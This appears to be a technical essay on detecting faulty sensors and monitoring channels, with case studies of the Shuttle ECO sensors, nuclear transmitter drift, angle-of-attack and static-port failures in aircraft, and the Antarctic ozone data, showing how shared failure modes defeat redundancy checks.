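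Each sensor contained a fine platinum wire whose electrical resistance fell sharply in liquid hydrogen. An electronics box in the Shuttle passed a constant current through the wire and measured the voltage. A high voltage meant the sensor was dry, and a low one meant it was wet. A broken circuit also produced a wet signal, so during fuelling, when every sensor should have read wet, it looked the same as a healthy one. Stopping the engines required two dry readings, so with three circuits broken, the fourth sensor could not trigger a shutdown.

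Launch controllers tested the Shuttle's engine cutoff sensor circuits by sending a simulated command that added enough voltage to override the wet signal. Martinez and Welzyn's *Lessons Learned from the Space Shuttle Engine Cutoff System (ECO) Anomalies* explains that a healthy circuit then produced 28 volts at the output of the electronics box. A break between the box and the sensor gave 14 volts, and a fault inside the box gave zero. The command could therefore detect faults in the electronics and breaks in the wiring to the sensor. It did not show whether the sensor would respond when the hydrogen level dropped, because the extra voltage came from the box.

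In April 2005, one circuit failed this test with the tank full, and another failed after the tank had been drained. NASA replaced the electronics box and a wiring harness, fuelled the same tank again in May and saw no fault. A third circuit failed at a launch attempt in July, with a different tank and box. Engineers then checked the whole electrical path at ordinary temperature and found no fault. They measured its resistance and used time-domain reflectometry, which sends a pulse along a wire and locates a break from the timing of the echo. They also repeated many of the launch-day conditions, but without loading the cold propellant.

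The simulated command had failed and the warm electrical checks had passed, but these results were consistent because the fault existed only when the hardware was cold. Controllers had been sending the command for only about a minute, after the tank was full, so failures may have started hours before anyone detected them. Later they applied the command continuously, and in September 2006 they could see that a circuit had failed about 40 minutes after liquid reached the sensors and 15 minutes after it reached the connector where the wires passed through the tank wall.

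The investigators spent much of their effort on the sensors instead. Some had poorly made joints, which might have opened in the cold and closed again afterwards. Wilson's *STS-114 Engine Cut-off Sensor Anomaly Technical Consultation Report* records a recommendation to test this at very low temperature. NASA tested 50 sensors in liquid hydrogen in December 2005, and none failed. In July 2006 a different sensor, which measured the 5 percent fuel level, failed repeatedly. NASA had not replaced it with a newly screened one, so engineers took the failures as support for the joint theory. But its wires ran through the same connector as those of the four cut-off sensors, so a bad connector could have explained the failures equally well.

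Before the July 2005 launch, technicians swapped the wiring of two sensors to help isolate the fault. If the failure stayed with the same electronics channel, the electronics box would be at fault, and if it moved to the other channel, the sensor would be. NASA was prepared to launch with three working circuits in either case. No failure appeared, and the launch went ahead. Martinez and Welzyn point out, however, that the test did not distinguish a bad sensor from a bad connector, and that a connector fault could have disabled several circuits together.

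In December 2007 two cut-off circuits failed almost simultaneously during a launch attempt, which made a shared cause hard to dismiss. On 18 December engineers filled the tank again without intending to launch. When the circuits failed, voltage readings showed that the break was outside the electronics box. The engineers then used reflectometry on the cold, failed circuits to trace the break to the connector area. Laboratory tests on the removed hardware later narrowed it to the outer plug.

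Small amounts of contamination, possibly silicone oil, air or water, had become non-conducting in the cold. Slight movement between the pins and sockets had then shifted the points of contact onto the contaminated areas. NASA soldered the pins to the sockets, and the redesigned connector worked on the next flight. The reflectometer that detected the fault worked on the same principle as a test that had detected nothing in 2005, but the circuit was in a different condition during the measurement. Anyone reporting a coverage figure therefore has to state the test conditions as well as the method.

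### From normal conditions to an accident

An accident can require a channel to measure values that rarely occur in normal service. Suppose the fourth pressurizer transmitter, which has a range of 1,700 to 2,500 psi, has developed a span error. It reads correctly at the top of the range and 50 psi too high at the bottom, and the error changes linearly in between. At 2,235 psi it reads about 17 psi high and comfortably passes the channel check. As the pressure falls, the error grows, and the channel signals a low-pressure trip only when the true pressure reaches 1,908 psi, which is below the 1,915 psi assumed in the accident analysis.

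Davis examined how often transmitters behave like this, using more than 6,000 calibrations from 18 nuclear plants. A zero shift, which affects the whole range equally, contributed to about 75 percent of significant drift cases. A span shift contributed to almost 50 percent, often together with a zero shift. But large errors away from the monitored value were uncommon. When a transmitter was within its drift limit at the top of its range, the chance that it exceeded the limit by more than 1 percent of span at some other test point was below 2 percent.

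The data support extrapolation for an ordinary transmitter if the plant adds an allowance for the remaining uncertainty, as the report proposed. The support is weaker for a transmitter that is already suspect, because the low percentage comes from a population in which most instruments were healthy. The report also kept periodic calibration as a backup, partly to catch unusual failures. According to ISA, the NRC had approved an industry report on online monitoring by 2002.

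For some quantities, readings during normal operation provide almost no information about whether the sensor is accurate. The pressure in the containment, the building around the reactor, is usually near zero and would rise sharply if a pipe burst. On a transmitter with a range of 0 to 60 psi, a 5 percent span error amounts to 0.015 psi at a normal reading of 0.3 psi and 3 psi at the top of the range. A sensor that has failed at the bottom of its range may also look normal. For these reasons, Davis considered online monitoring unsuitable for containment pressure and for the flow in emergency feedwater lines that usually carry no water. A calibration with applied pressure can test these instruments across their range.

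Even a full calibration takes place in ordinary conditions, so it cannot show whether a transmitter inside the containment would work in the hot steam and radiation it may face in an accident. Because plants cannot recreate those conditions around an installed transmitter as a routine test, US rules require them to qualify such equipment in advance, commonly by artificially ageing a sample and exposing it to simulated accident conditions.

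Qualification tests are done on a sample, so how well their results apply to an installed unit depends on how alike the two are. Rosemount supplied the models that lost oil at Millstone as qualified for earthquakes and accident environments, but some units still leaked in normal service. The Shuttle's connectors also passed new qualification tests after the supplier changed the socket design and the silicone material, but according to Martinez and Welzyn, the test samples had not spent years plugged together. On the tanks flown after the loss of Columbia in 2003, the connectors had been plugged together for about 50 months on average, up from about 14 before, and the tests could not have revealed a fault that took that long to develop.

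## Finding the faulty channel when readings disagree

Operators at Millstone and Salem noticed their faulty channels because the readings differed from those of other channels measuring the same quantity. A difference is evidence of a fault only if it is larger than healthy channels would produce, and even then it does not show which channel is wrong.

### How far apart healthy readings can be

If two channels measure the same true value *x* with errors *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, they read *x* + *e*<sub>1</sub> and *x* + *e*<sub>2</sub>. The difference between the readings is *e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub>. The true value cancels, so operators can compare the channels without knowing it.

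Let each channel be uncertain by 1.0 percent of span (the width of its measuring range), meaning that its error stays within ±1.0 percent about 95 percent of the time. Adding the two limits gives 2.0 percent, but the readings will differ by that much only if both errors are large at once and in opposite directions. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the uncertainty of the difference is the root sum of squares:

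√(1.0² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.4 percent of span

This is the agreement criterion for the pair. For pressurizer transmitters with a span of 800 psi, it is about 11 psi. The 40 psi criterion in the earlier example would suit channels that are each uncertain by about 28 psi. If the operator can read each indicator only to within 0.5 percent of span, the squares of the two reading errors are also added under the root, and the criterion rises from 1.4 to 1.6 percent of span.

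Allowing two channels to differ by 2.0 percent instead of 1.4 reduces false alarms but misses more small faults. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a healthy pair differs by more than 1.4 percent about 5 percent of the time, and by more than 2.0 percent about 0.6 percent of the time. Four channels form six pairs, so the chance that at least one healthy pair exceeds the 1.4 percent limit is about 20 percent. A limit of about 1.9 percent brings that chance back to 5 percent. Calibration errors persist, so a healthy pair that exceeds the limit one day will probably exceed it the next, and repeating the comparison won't clear it.

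The errors may not be independent. If technicians calibrated both channels against the same slightly inaccurate gauge, the gauge's error cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other, so the channels can agree with each other more closely than either agrees with the true value. When half of each channel's error variance is shared in this way, the correct criterion is 1.0 percent, and 1.4 percent is too loose.

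### Three against one, and two against two

Suppose channels A, B, C and D read 50.1, 50.4, 49.8 and 53.0 percent of span. A, B and C differ from one another by at most 0.6, well within the criterion. D differs from them by 2.6 to 3.2, which exceeds even the wider limit of 1.9. A majority vote therefore identifies D as the faulty channel.

The operator here counts votes among the channels to decide which reading to disbelieve, whereas the reactor's trip logic counts them to decide whether to shut the reactor down. With only two channels, the operator can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which channel is faulty. With three, the operator can identify one faulty channel if the other two are healthy.

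Now suppose the four channels read 50.1, 50.3, 52.8 and 53.0. A and B agree to within 0.2, as do C and D, but the two pairs differ by at least 2.5. Two channels must be wrong, and the vote cannot show which two. The average and the median are both 51.55, which is at least 1.25 percent of span away from every reading and is probably wrong whichever pair is healthy.

Old records may help, for example by showing that C and D rose over the past month while A and B stayed constant. That could mean that C and D drifted, or that the true value rose and A and B failed to follow it. The operator needs evidence from outside the four channels to tell which happened.

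### Using a physical law to break the tie

The steam and water in a pressurizer are at the boiling point, which depends on pressure. According to steam tables, it is about 653°F for a reading of 2,235 psi and about 656°F for 2,290. If three channels read 2,235 and the fourth reads 2,290, an accurate thermometer in the vessel can show which value is more plausible.

The thermometer has to be accurate enough to show which of the conflicting pressure readings is right. Near these conditions, a 1°F error corresponds to about 16 psi, which is small compared with a disagreement of 55 psi but not with one of 20 psi. The law relating temperature to pressure also has to hold at the time of the measurement. During a rapid pressure change, the steam and water may be at different temperatures, which would make the inferred pressure wrong even if the thermometer is right.

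In analytical redundancy, engineers calculate a quantity from other measurements and a known physical law instead of installing another channel to measure it. They can express the test as a parity equation, a combination of readings that equals zero, apart from small measurement errors, when every instrument is working properly. The simplest example is the difference between two readings of the same pressure.

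A mass balance gives another. Suppose the four disputed channels measure the flow of water in a main pipe, on a span of 0 to 100 kilograms per second, so that the readings in percent are also flows in kilograms per second. The pipe splits into a north branch and a south branch, each with its own meter. If no water leaks out or accumulates at the junction, whatever enters it must leave it:

*r* = main flow − north flow − south flow

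The residual *r* should be close to zero. The branch meters read 30.2 and 20.1, for a total of 50.3. If each is uncertain by 0.5, the residual for a main-pipe channel is uncertain by √(1.0² + 0.5² + 0.5²), or about 1.2.

| Main-pipe channel | Reading | Residual | Within 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.1 | −0.2 | Yes |
| B | 50.3 | 0.0 | Yes |
| C | 52.8 | +2.5 | No |
| D | 53.0 | +2.7 | No |

The balance supports A and B. If C and D were right, A and B would be faulty and there would also have to be another problem, such as a branch meter reading about 2.6 low or a leak of that size at the junction.

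In general, the readings can be written as **y** = **Hx** + **e** + **f**, where **x** holds the true values, **H** describes how the readings depend on them, **e** holds the ordinary errors and **f** the faults. Engineers look for a row of weights **w** such that **wH** = 0. Multiplying the readings by **w** removes the true values and leaves only **we** + **wf**. For one main meter and two branch meters, the weights are 1, −1 and −1.

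A single equation detects a fault but may not locate it. If there were only one main meter, a residual of +2.6 could mean that this meter reads too high or that a branch meter reads too low. More equations can separate these possibilities. Suppose each branch fills a tank with no outlet. The flow in each branch should then match the rate at which the mass of water in its tank grows, calculated from a level gauge. Each fault produces a different pattern of residuals across the junction balance and the two tank balances.

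| Faulty instrument | Junction balance | North tank balance | South tank balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main flow meter | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| North flow meter | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| South flow meter | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| North level gauge | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| South level gauge | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Each of the five faults produces a different pattern. The level gauge entries refer to span errors, because a constant offset does not change the calculated rate of rise and would not show up in any of the three balances. A leak at the junction would produce the same pattern as a main meter reading too high, so an engineer who assumes the plant is behaving normally would blame the meter for a real loss of water.

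### How one bad reading can make healthy channels look faulty

In online monitoring, a bad reading that enters the estimate can shift the expected values for healthy channels. Engineers call this spillover.

In the three-against-one example, the simple average of 50.1, 50.4, 49.8 and 53.0 is 50.8. If all four channels were healthy, each should differ from the average by no more than about 0.87 percent of span. This limit is narrower than the 1.4 percent for a pair because each channel is part of the average.

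| Channel | Reading | Deviation from the average of all four | Deviation from the average of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.1 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| B | 50.4 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| C | 49.8 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| D | 53.0 | +2.2 | +2.9 |

D fails, but so does C, which is healthy. D's error has raised the average by 0.7, making C, the lowest healthy reading, look too low. Leaving each channel out of its own estimate does not fix this, because D is still included in the estimates for A, B and C. A better method is to remove the channel with the largest deviation and recalculate. Without D, the other three agree closely. In the two-against-two example, all four channels fail because they deviate from the average by 1.25 to 1.45, so this method gives no good reason to remove one pair rather than the other.

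Averaging works only where several channels measure the same quantity. Davis also covers pattern recognition, which estimates a reading from other measurements that normally move with it. In a power station, for example, steam flow, feedwater flow and electrical output rise and fall together. A computer can learn this relation from records from when the instruments were working properly, without anyone writing down a physical law.

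Suppose a computer estimates feedwater flow by averaging steam flow and electrical output, all expressed as percentages of their full-power values. If the steam flow meter drifts up by 4 points, the estimate rises by 2, and the healthy feedwater meter appears to read 2 points low. Averaging ten inputs would cut the false deviation to 0.4 points but add more instruments that could fail. More elaborate methods compare the current set of readings with stored sets from the past. With these methods, a steam flow meter that drifts up can make the plant appear to be at higher power, which raises the estimates for the other instruments too.

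Davis accounts for the estimate's uncertainty separately when setting a channel's limits. The report describes online monitoring as very effective at finding degraded channels at several plants, but a working group of utilities helped write it to win the NRC's approval for longer calibration intervals, so that assessment comes from people who wanted the method adopted. A method that finds degraded channels well may still make their neighbours look faulty. Before condemning several channels, an operator should remove the worst one and check whether the others still look faulty.

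The estimate is also valid only in conditions that the stored records cover. If the plant enters a state that is not in the records, the estimate may be wrong even when every instrument is right.

### Flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan in southern France for a series of checks before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. This angle increases as the aircraft slows in level flight, and above a certain angle the wings stall and lose much of their lift.

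Three days before the flight, workers rinsed the aircraft without protecting the sensors, and water got into sensors 1 and 2. The water froze during the cruise, leaving the sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. BEA's *Information Sheet I*, a summary by the French accident investigation bureau, says they stopped at about 32,000 feet and did not move again. The bureau's full findings are in BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), and Albright (2016) reproduces many of them.

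Those angles were normal for cruise, so neither sensor looked wrong when it froze. The investigators noted that the sensors had stuck almost simultaneously and at nearly identical values, because the same rinse had disabled both. They also found that the aircraft's surveillance system gave the crew no warning.

The crew later slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet to check its automatic stall protection, and the true angle of attack rose well above 4 degrees. Sensor 3 was still working, but its reading would have been far from those of the other two sensors, which agreed closely, so a majority vote would have rejected the only correct reading.

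The two frozen sensors had already made the protection inoperative, and they also corrupted the speed limits on the pilots' displays. Normally a limit shows how slowly the aircraft can fly before the protection intervenes. With the measured angle stuck, the calculated limits became proportional to the current speed, so the limit at which the pilots were waiting for the protection to act kept falling as the aircraft slowed.

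The aircraft slowed past 107 knots, the minimum speed that working protection should have maintained. The stall warning sounded seven seconds later, at 99 knots. The investigators concluded from the angle of attack at which it sounded that sensor 3 was working. The two frozen sensors had therefore not completely blocked sensor 3's correct reading, but it reached the crew only as a warning that the aircraft was about to stall.

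The crew lost control, and all seven people on board died. The frozen sensors were only part of the cause. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the Airbus manual called for crews to do this check at or above 10,000 feet and to plan for the system failing it. The crew improvised the check at a much lower altitude. After the stall warning, the horizontal stabiliser stayed fully nose-up, and with the engines at high thrust the captain could not keep the nose down.

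The aircraft had also produced a clue that did not depend on counting how many sensors agreed. In steady flight, the wings' lift must equal the aircraft's weight, and lift depends on speed and angle of attack. One computer calculated the weight from speed and angle of attack, and another calculated it from the takeoff weight and the fuel used. The two results diverged, and the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight, appeared on a cockpit display. The investigators found that the crew did not notice it.

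This comparison amounts to a parity equation. At a fixed angle and flap setting, lift is proportional to the square of speed. If the measured angle stays at 4 degrees while the aircraft slows from 250 to 180 knots, the calculated weight falls by almost half, even though the aircraft has burned little fuel. The message did not identify the faulty sensor, and a faulty airspeed reading might have produced a similar discrepancy. But it showed that agreement between sensors 1 and 2 was not enough reason to trust them.

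*A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* describes an incident six years later in which a flight control computer rejected the data based on sensor 3, the only one that had not frozen, because they differed from the data based on sensors 1 and 2. This time the frozen sensors indicated too high an angle, so the protection pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not about to stall. The pilots had to hold the sidestick most of the way back to fly level.

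The aircraft's maintenance system also flagged sensor 3 as faulty. The pilots switched off the unit that processed its data, but nothing changed, so they switched it on again. Technicians on the ground then looked at the three angles and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. After the pilots switched off the unit connected to sensor 2, the computers no longer had two matching sources, and the protection switched off.

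Airbus already had an emergency procedure that followed this logic. The procedure, given in EASA's *Blocked AOA Probes* (2012), tells pilots facing an uncontrollable nose-down attitude to switch off two of the three air data units. This makes a majority impossible and stops the automatic action that the majority was causing, so the pilots do not have to work out which sensor is right. However, the aircraft also loses its protection if it really does approach a stall.

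### Low ozone over Antarctica

The opposite mistake is to treat a correct reading as an instrument fault because its value seems impossible. In 1984, NASA scientists had to decide whether suspect ozone measurements from the Nimbus-7 satellite were correct or caused by an instrument fault. Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, and scientists measure the total amount overhead in Dobson units (DU). 300 DU corresponds to a layer of pure ozone 3 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure.

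The satellite recorded ultraviolet light scattered back from the Earth, and a computer used this to estimate the amount of ozone, using 21 standard profiles of how ozone might vary with height. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives the range of totals in these profiles as 200 to 650 DU. The computer could not reliably process data far outside that range, so it flagged them. RealClimate puts the lower limit for this flag at 180 DU.

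Data processing was running about nine months late, and the team did not process the October 1983 measurements until June 1984. The computer then rejected a large share of the data over Antarctica. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the NASA data, recall that the team first suspected the satellite. It was well past its one-year design lifetime, and its ultraviolet instruments had already been contaminated. The team soon ruled out a malfunction. As RealClimate notes, values outside the polar region looked normal, which would be hard to explain if the whole instrument had failed.

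The team next looked for a ground measurement. The South Pole station used a type of instrument that had measured ozone for decades, and NASA regarded the station as a reliable reference. For October 1983 it had reported about 300 DU, roughly twice the satellite's value. This also looked right historically, since NOAA gives about 300 DU as the typical spring value in the first Antarctic measurements of the 1950s.

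The ground reading was wrong. Bhartia and McPeters attribute it to a presumed operator error, and RealClimate reports that someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument. The station's scientists later withdrew the data. At the time, however, NASA had only two measurements. They differed by a factor of two, and the more trusted one agreed with past experience. NASA could not tell from the disagreement alone which was wrong.

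New measurements from the South Pole in October 1984 confirmed the low satellite values. In December the NASA team submitted a summary of its results for a conference the following August, but in May 1985 Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply. NASA's satellite maps then showed that the loss covered an area the size of a continent. In *Total ozone decrease at South Pole, Antarctica, 1964–1985*, Komhyr, Grass and Leonard (1986) presented a corrected history of the South Pole measurements, which showed that ozone there had fallen by roughly 20 percent since the mid-1960s, with the largest decreases in October and November.

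The evidence supports the claim that NASA found the anomaly independently, but it does not settle how quickly. Bhartia and McPeters dispute the popular story that NASA's computer threw the low values away and nobody noticed until the British paper appeared. They say their team noticed the problem within hours and analysed it within days. They have an obvious interest in defending the team's work, but the conference summary of December 1984 predates the British paper by five months. Joseph Farman, in an interview that a reader quotes on RealClimate, complained that nobody had been looking at the flagged data, but he also thought NASA knew of the low values by about January 1985.

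Other independent measurements existed that the team was not using. In October 1983 Shanklin had written to a NASA centre to report values of around 200 DU at Halley Bay and ask whether satellite data could confirm them. The centre did not manage the satellite instruments, and the relevant data were still unprocessed. Halley Bay did not send its measurements to the international archive. A Japanese station had found unusually low ozone in 1982, but few people noticed its report. With these measurements, the team would have had more reason to question the South Pole reading.

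It was reasonable to flag the low values, because the computer couldn't interpret them reliably using the standard profiles, but the flag didn't prove that the instrument was faulty. As a temporary solution, the team extended the profiles below 200 DU. The new profiles had the wrong shape at some heights, but the resulting map closely resembled later ones made with better profiles.

### What a vote assumes

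A vote identifies the faulty channel when most channels are healthy and the faulty ones are unlikely to agree with each other. The less likely that agreement is, the stronger the result. Suppose each of four channels independently has a 1 in 100 chance of being faulty, and A, B and C agree while D does not. A single fault in D is then about 10,000 times as likely as separate faults in A, B and C. The ratio is even higher in practice, because the three faults would also have to produce nearly the same error.

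If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that some common cause has shifted A, B and C together, the odds that D is the faulty channel fall to about 10 to 1. The same three-to-one split in the readings is then much weaker evidence that D is faulty.

Knowing about the rinse could have changed which sensors the crew of Flight 888T had reason to trust. Suppose a sensor ordinarily has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on its own, but after an unprotected rinse there is a 1 in 20 chance that sensors 1 and 2 freeze together at similar angles. If those two then disagree with sensor 3, they are about five times as likely to be wrong as sensor 3 is. The investigators did not calculate these probabilities, which only illustrate how knowing about a shared exposure can reverse a majority vote.

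A vote also gives every channel the same weight, whatever its record. An operator may have good reason to trust a recently calibrated channel more than two last calibrated over a year ago. NASA made this kind of judgement when it gave weight to the South Pole station's long record. The station's past reliability was relevant, but it was not proof that staff had operated the instrument correctly in October 1983.

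The number of channels on each side is therefore only a starting point for the pressurizer crew. If the three channels reading 2,235 psi have different transmitters with separate sensing lines, the fourth, at 2,290, is probably wrong. If all three use a transmitter model prone to oil loss, and steam and water are in equilibrium, a reliable vessel temperature near 656°F would favour the fourth channel even though the other three agree.

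## Checks that share the monitor's own failure mode

The three agreeing pressurizer channels could mislead the crew only if they were all wrong by nearly the same amount. If their transmitters had lost oil at very different rates, the readings would have spread apart and the crew would have known that something was wrong.

A shared failure mode is a fault or condition that corrupts a monitor and also makes a check of that monitor pass. It is easy to confuse with a common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one cause. Suppose a fault adds errors *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> to two channels whose ordinary errors are *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>. The difference between their readings is then:

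(*e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub>) + (*f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub>)

A common-cause failure can make both *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> large, but the channel check passes only if they are nearly equal. For example, if the agreement criterion is 11 psi and we ignore ordinary errors, errors of 60 and 55 psi would pass the check, but errors of 60 and 20 psi would fail it.

A shared failure mode can also involve just one faulty channel, if the check takes its evidence from that same channel.

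| Event | Common-cause failure? | Shared failure mode? |
|---|---|---|
| One fault cuts the power to all four channels | Yes | No, because the crew can see the loss |
| One defect makes four channels drift by very different amounts | Yes | No, because the readings spread apart |
| One defect makes four channels drift by the same amount | Yes | Yes, for the channel check |
| One computer fails, and the "second opinion" comes from the same computer | No | Yes, for that second opinion |

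A check that shares the monitor's failure mode can pass even when the channel is faulty, and the crew may then trust the channel more than before. When a power failure disables every channel, the crew at least knows that it has lost them.

A shared failure mode also differs from an ordinary gap in coverage. A functional test bypasses the transmitter, so it would pass whatever state the transmitter was in. A channel check examines the transmitter and would miss a large drift only if the readings used for comparison had drifted the same way. Such a check can have an excellent record, because it catches the single faults that happen most often.

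### How a check comes to share a fault

| What the check and the channel share | Example | Why the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing point | Several altimeters take air from the same openings | A blockage gives them all the same wrong pressure |
| Physical principle | Several gauges infer a water level from the weight of a column of water | Gas displaces water in every column |
| Design or software | Two computers run the same program | Both make the same mistake when converting the signal |
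| Calibrator or technician | One technician adjusts four channels to match one gauge | All four take on the gauge's error |
| Environment | Rinse water freezes in two sensors | Both stick at nearly the same value |
| Assumption in the analysis | The channel's design and its calibration both assume a full water column | The calibration never tests whether the column is full |

Suppose a technician's test gauge reads 20 psi low, so it shows 2,235 psi when the true pressure is 2,255. If the technician adjusts four transmitters to match it, all four will read 20 psi low, and another calibration with the same gauge will find no error, even if a different technician does it. Two technicians with separate gauges will still make the same mistake if they follow a written procedure that tells them to leave the wrong valve closed.

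Shared software causes a similar problem. If two computers run the same program on the same input, comparing their outputs can reveal a hardware fault in one of them, but not a mistake in the program. Similarly, two AI monitors built from the same model could miss the same problems.

A shared assumption is harder to find because it may not appear on any equipment list. A technician can apply exact test pressures to a level transmitter and confirm that it measures each one accurately, but the pressure corresponds to the real water level only if the water column next to the vessel is full.

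### Aeroperú Flight 603

Shortly after midnight on 2 October 1996, an Aeroperú Boeing 757 took off from Lima for Santiago with 70 people on board. Maintenance workers had polished the lower front of the fuselage and put masking tape over the static ports, small openings used to measure outside air pressure. Nobody had removed the tape. Albright, in *case study aeroperu 603*, notes that the ports were about 15 feet above the ground and that the tape matched the colour around them. The captain missed it during his inspection.

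An altimeter converts static pressure into altitude. An airspeed indicator subtracts static pressure from the higher pressure in the forward-facing pitot tube. The aircraft had three separate systems for these measurements, including a standby set, each with static ports on both sides of the fuselage. Ladkin (1996), who collected the early evidence, called the blockage a common failure mode of all three. At the time, investigators had recovered only the left-hand ports, but because a tube connected the two sides, tape on the left alone would have degraded every system.

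Within seconds of takeoff, the first officer reported that all the altimeters were stuck. They later began to move because the tape only partially blocked the ports, according to Fear of Landing's *"It must be fictitious!" Aeroperu 603*. Their movement made them harder to dismiss than if they had stayed stuck.

About four minutes into the flight, the first officer asked the controller whether the aircraft was at 4,000 feet, and the controller said it was. The controller's radar could measure the aircraft's position but relied on its transponder for altitude. The transponder is a radio that replies to the radar with the altitude calculated on board, so the altitude on the controller's screen depended on the same taped ports as the cockpit altimeters. Neither the pilots nor the controller realised this. Over the next 24 minutes, the controller gave or confirmed an altitude at least eight times.

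Meanwhile, several alarms sounded in the cockpit. Some were false, including a wind-shear warning in calm air and an overspeed warning that continued until the crash. When the stall warning sounded, the captain called it "fictitious", but the first officer disagreed. The stall warning used angle-of-attack vanes, so the tape had not affected it.

Then an automatic voice warned "too low, terrain" 22 times in 45 seconds. The warning relied on the radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface below. The first officer questioned the controller, who replied that they were at about 10,000 feet and over the sea. According to Fear of Landing, the aircraft climbed gently above 2,500 feet, where the warning stopped. The crew's altimeters had shown no climb, so they took the silence as a sign that the warning had been false.

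The warning returned at 1:10. The first officer asked for the altitude again, and the controller gave it as 9,700 feet. Thirty-nine seconds later, the aircraft hit the water. It rose briefly, rolled over and crashed, killing everyone on board.

| Evidence | Source of the information | Corrupted by the tape? | Indication late in the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit altimeters | Static pressure | Yes | About 9,700 feet |
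| Altitude from the controller | Aircraft's transponder, using static pressure | Yes | 9,700 feet |
| Airspeed indicators | Pitot pressure minus static pressure | Yes | 370 knots |
| Overspeed warning | Calculated airspeed | Yes | Too fast |
| Ground speed from the controller | Movement of the aircraft on radar | No | About 220 knots |
| Stall warning | Airflow vanes | No | Close to a stall |
| Terrain warning | Radio altimeter | No | Too low |

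Trapped air can explain the false speeds as well as the false altitudes. As the aircraft climbed, the pressure behind the tape stayed too high, which made the airspeed read low. As it descended, the trapped pressure was too low, so the indicated airspeed was too high and kept rising with the engines at idle. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-23A N52AW, Wednesday 2 October 1996*, the aircraft first hit the sea at 260 knots, while the captain's instruments showed 450 knots and 9,500 feet.

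In a standard atmosphere, the pressure at 9,500 feet is about 300 hectopascals lower than at sea level. An airspeed indicator using that lower static pressure would show about 475 knots at a real speed of 260, close to the captain's reading. The altitude and speed errors were therefore consistent only because both came from the same trapped pressure.

The Peruvian investigators blamed the maintenance staff for leaving the tape in place, and the captain for not following the terrain warning procedure and overlooking the radio altimeters. In an unofficial translation quoted by Fear of Landing, they also say that the first officer should have pressed the captain harder. Those criticisms are fair as far as the procedures go, but the crew had already heard several false alarms, and altitude was the one quantity that someone outside the aircraft seemed to have confirmed.

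### The same question in France

On 14 March 2025, the crew of a small business jet flying from Limoges to Paris asked a controller a similar question. The jet had two air data systems, each with its own computer, and a standby altimeter connected to the second system's ports, according to BEA's *Preliminary report concerning the Serious incident to the CESSNA Citation 525 CJ1* (2025).

During the climb, the pilots saw that their displays disagreed by about 1,000 feet. As they recalled, the standby altimeter gave a third value, so they could not tell which was right. Once the captain's display showed flight level 180, nominally 18,000 feet, they asked the controller to confirm their level. The controller said the screen also showed 180. The altitude from satellite navigation was about 15,650 feet.

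The active transponder took its altitude from the first air data computer, which also fed the captain's display. Tests after the flight showed that this computer was faulty. After the apparent confirmation and some other comparisons, the pilots decided that the co-pilot's display was wrong and switched both displays to the faulty computer, so their main displays no longer disagreed.

With the autopilot on, the aircraft slowly descended while the pilots believed it was flying level. By 18:42 their displays showed 9,000 feet, but the aircraft was about 700 feet above the ground. The captain reported that a terrain warning sounded, and he took control and climbed using what he could see outside. The aircraft landed safely, but while it was on the ground, a controller's screen still showed it at 13,000 feet.

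The false altitude had also reached the systems meant to catch such errors. Controllers' automatic alerts for aircraft flying too low or too close together used the altitude from the transponder, as did collision-avoidance equipment on nearby aircraft. The terrain warning worked because it used the radio altimeter, which did not depend on either air data computer.

It is less certain that the co-pilot's display was correct. The pilots recalled it reading 12,600 feet at the start of the cruise, but the satellite altitude did not fall to that value until about 17 minutes later. They may have misremembered the time, or the second system may also have had an error. The BEA could not reproduce a fault in that system, but had not ruled out an intermittent one.

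French air traffic services had known about the problem since 2010, when a Pilatus PC-12 with a leaking static line flew about 2,000 feet above its cleared level. It passed an Air France jet, and the crews estimated the separation at 15 to 30 metres horizontally and about 100 feet vertically. The services then told controllers to keep other aircraft to the side of any aircraft with a doubtful altitude, to ask its pilot to stop transmitting it, and to say that they could not cross-check it. Similar incidents followed in 2020 and 2022.

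The two controllers who took the call in 2025 had read the current version of this instruction but could not remember its contents. They did not recognise the pilots' question as a report of an unreliable altimeter. After the terrain warning had sounded, another controller, who had practised a similar case in training, told the crew not to rely on the altitude on his screen.

A request to "confirm our altitude" can sound routine. The controller is more likely to recognise the problem if the pilot says "our altimeters disagree, and your figure may come from the faulty one".

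### Gas in the reference legs

In a boiling water reactor, the water boils inside the reactor vessel and has to cover the fuel. The channels that measure its level compare its pressure with that of a second column of water, the reference leg, in a pipe beside the vessel. Condensing steam normally keeps the reference leg full to a fixed height.

Let *H* be the height of the full reference leg, *h* the water level in the vessel, ρ the density of the water and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. If both columns have the same density, the pressure difference is Δ*p* = ρ*g*(*H* − *h*), and the channel calculates the level as:

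*h* = *H* − Δ*p*/(ρ*g*)

If the reference leg loses a height *d* of water, the pressure difference falls by ρ*gd*, and the channel reads too high by *d*. Real channels also have to correct for the different temperatures of the two columns, but they still read too high.

Gases that do not condense with the steam can dissolve in the water in the reference leg. When the pressure drops, they come out of the water and push some of it out of the leg. The operators then see a high level when the true level may be low.

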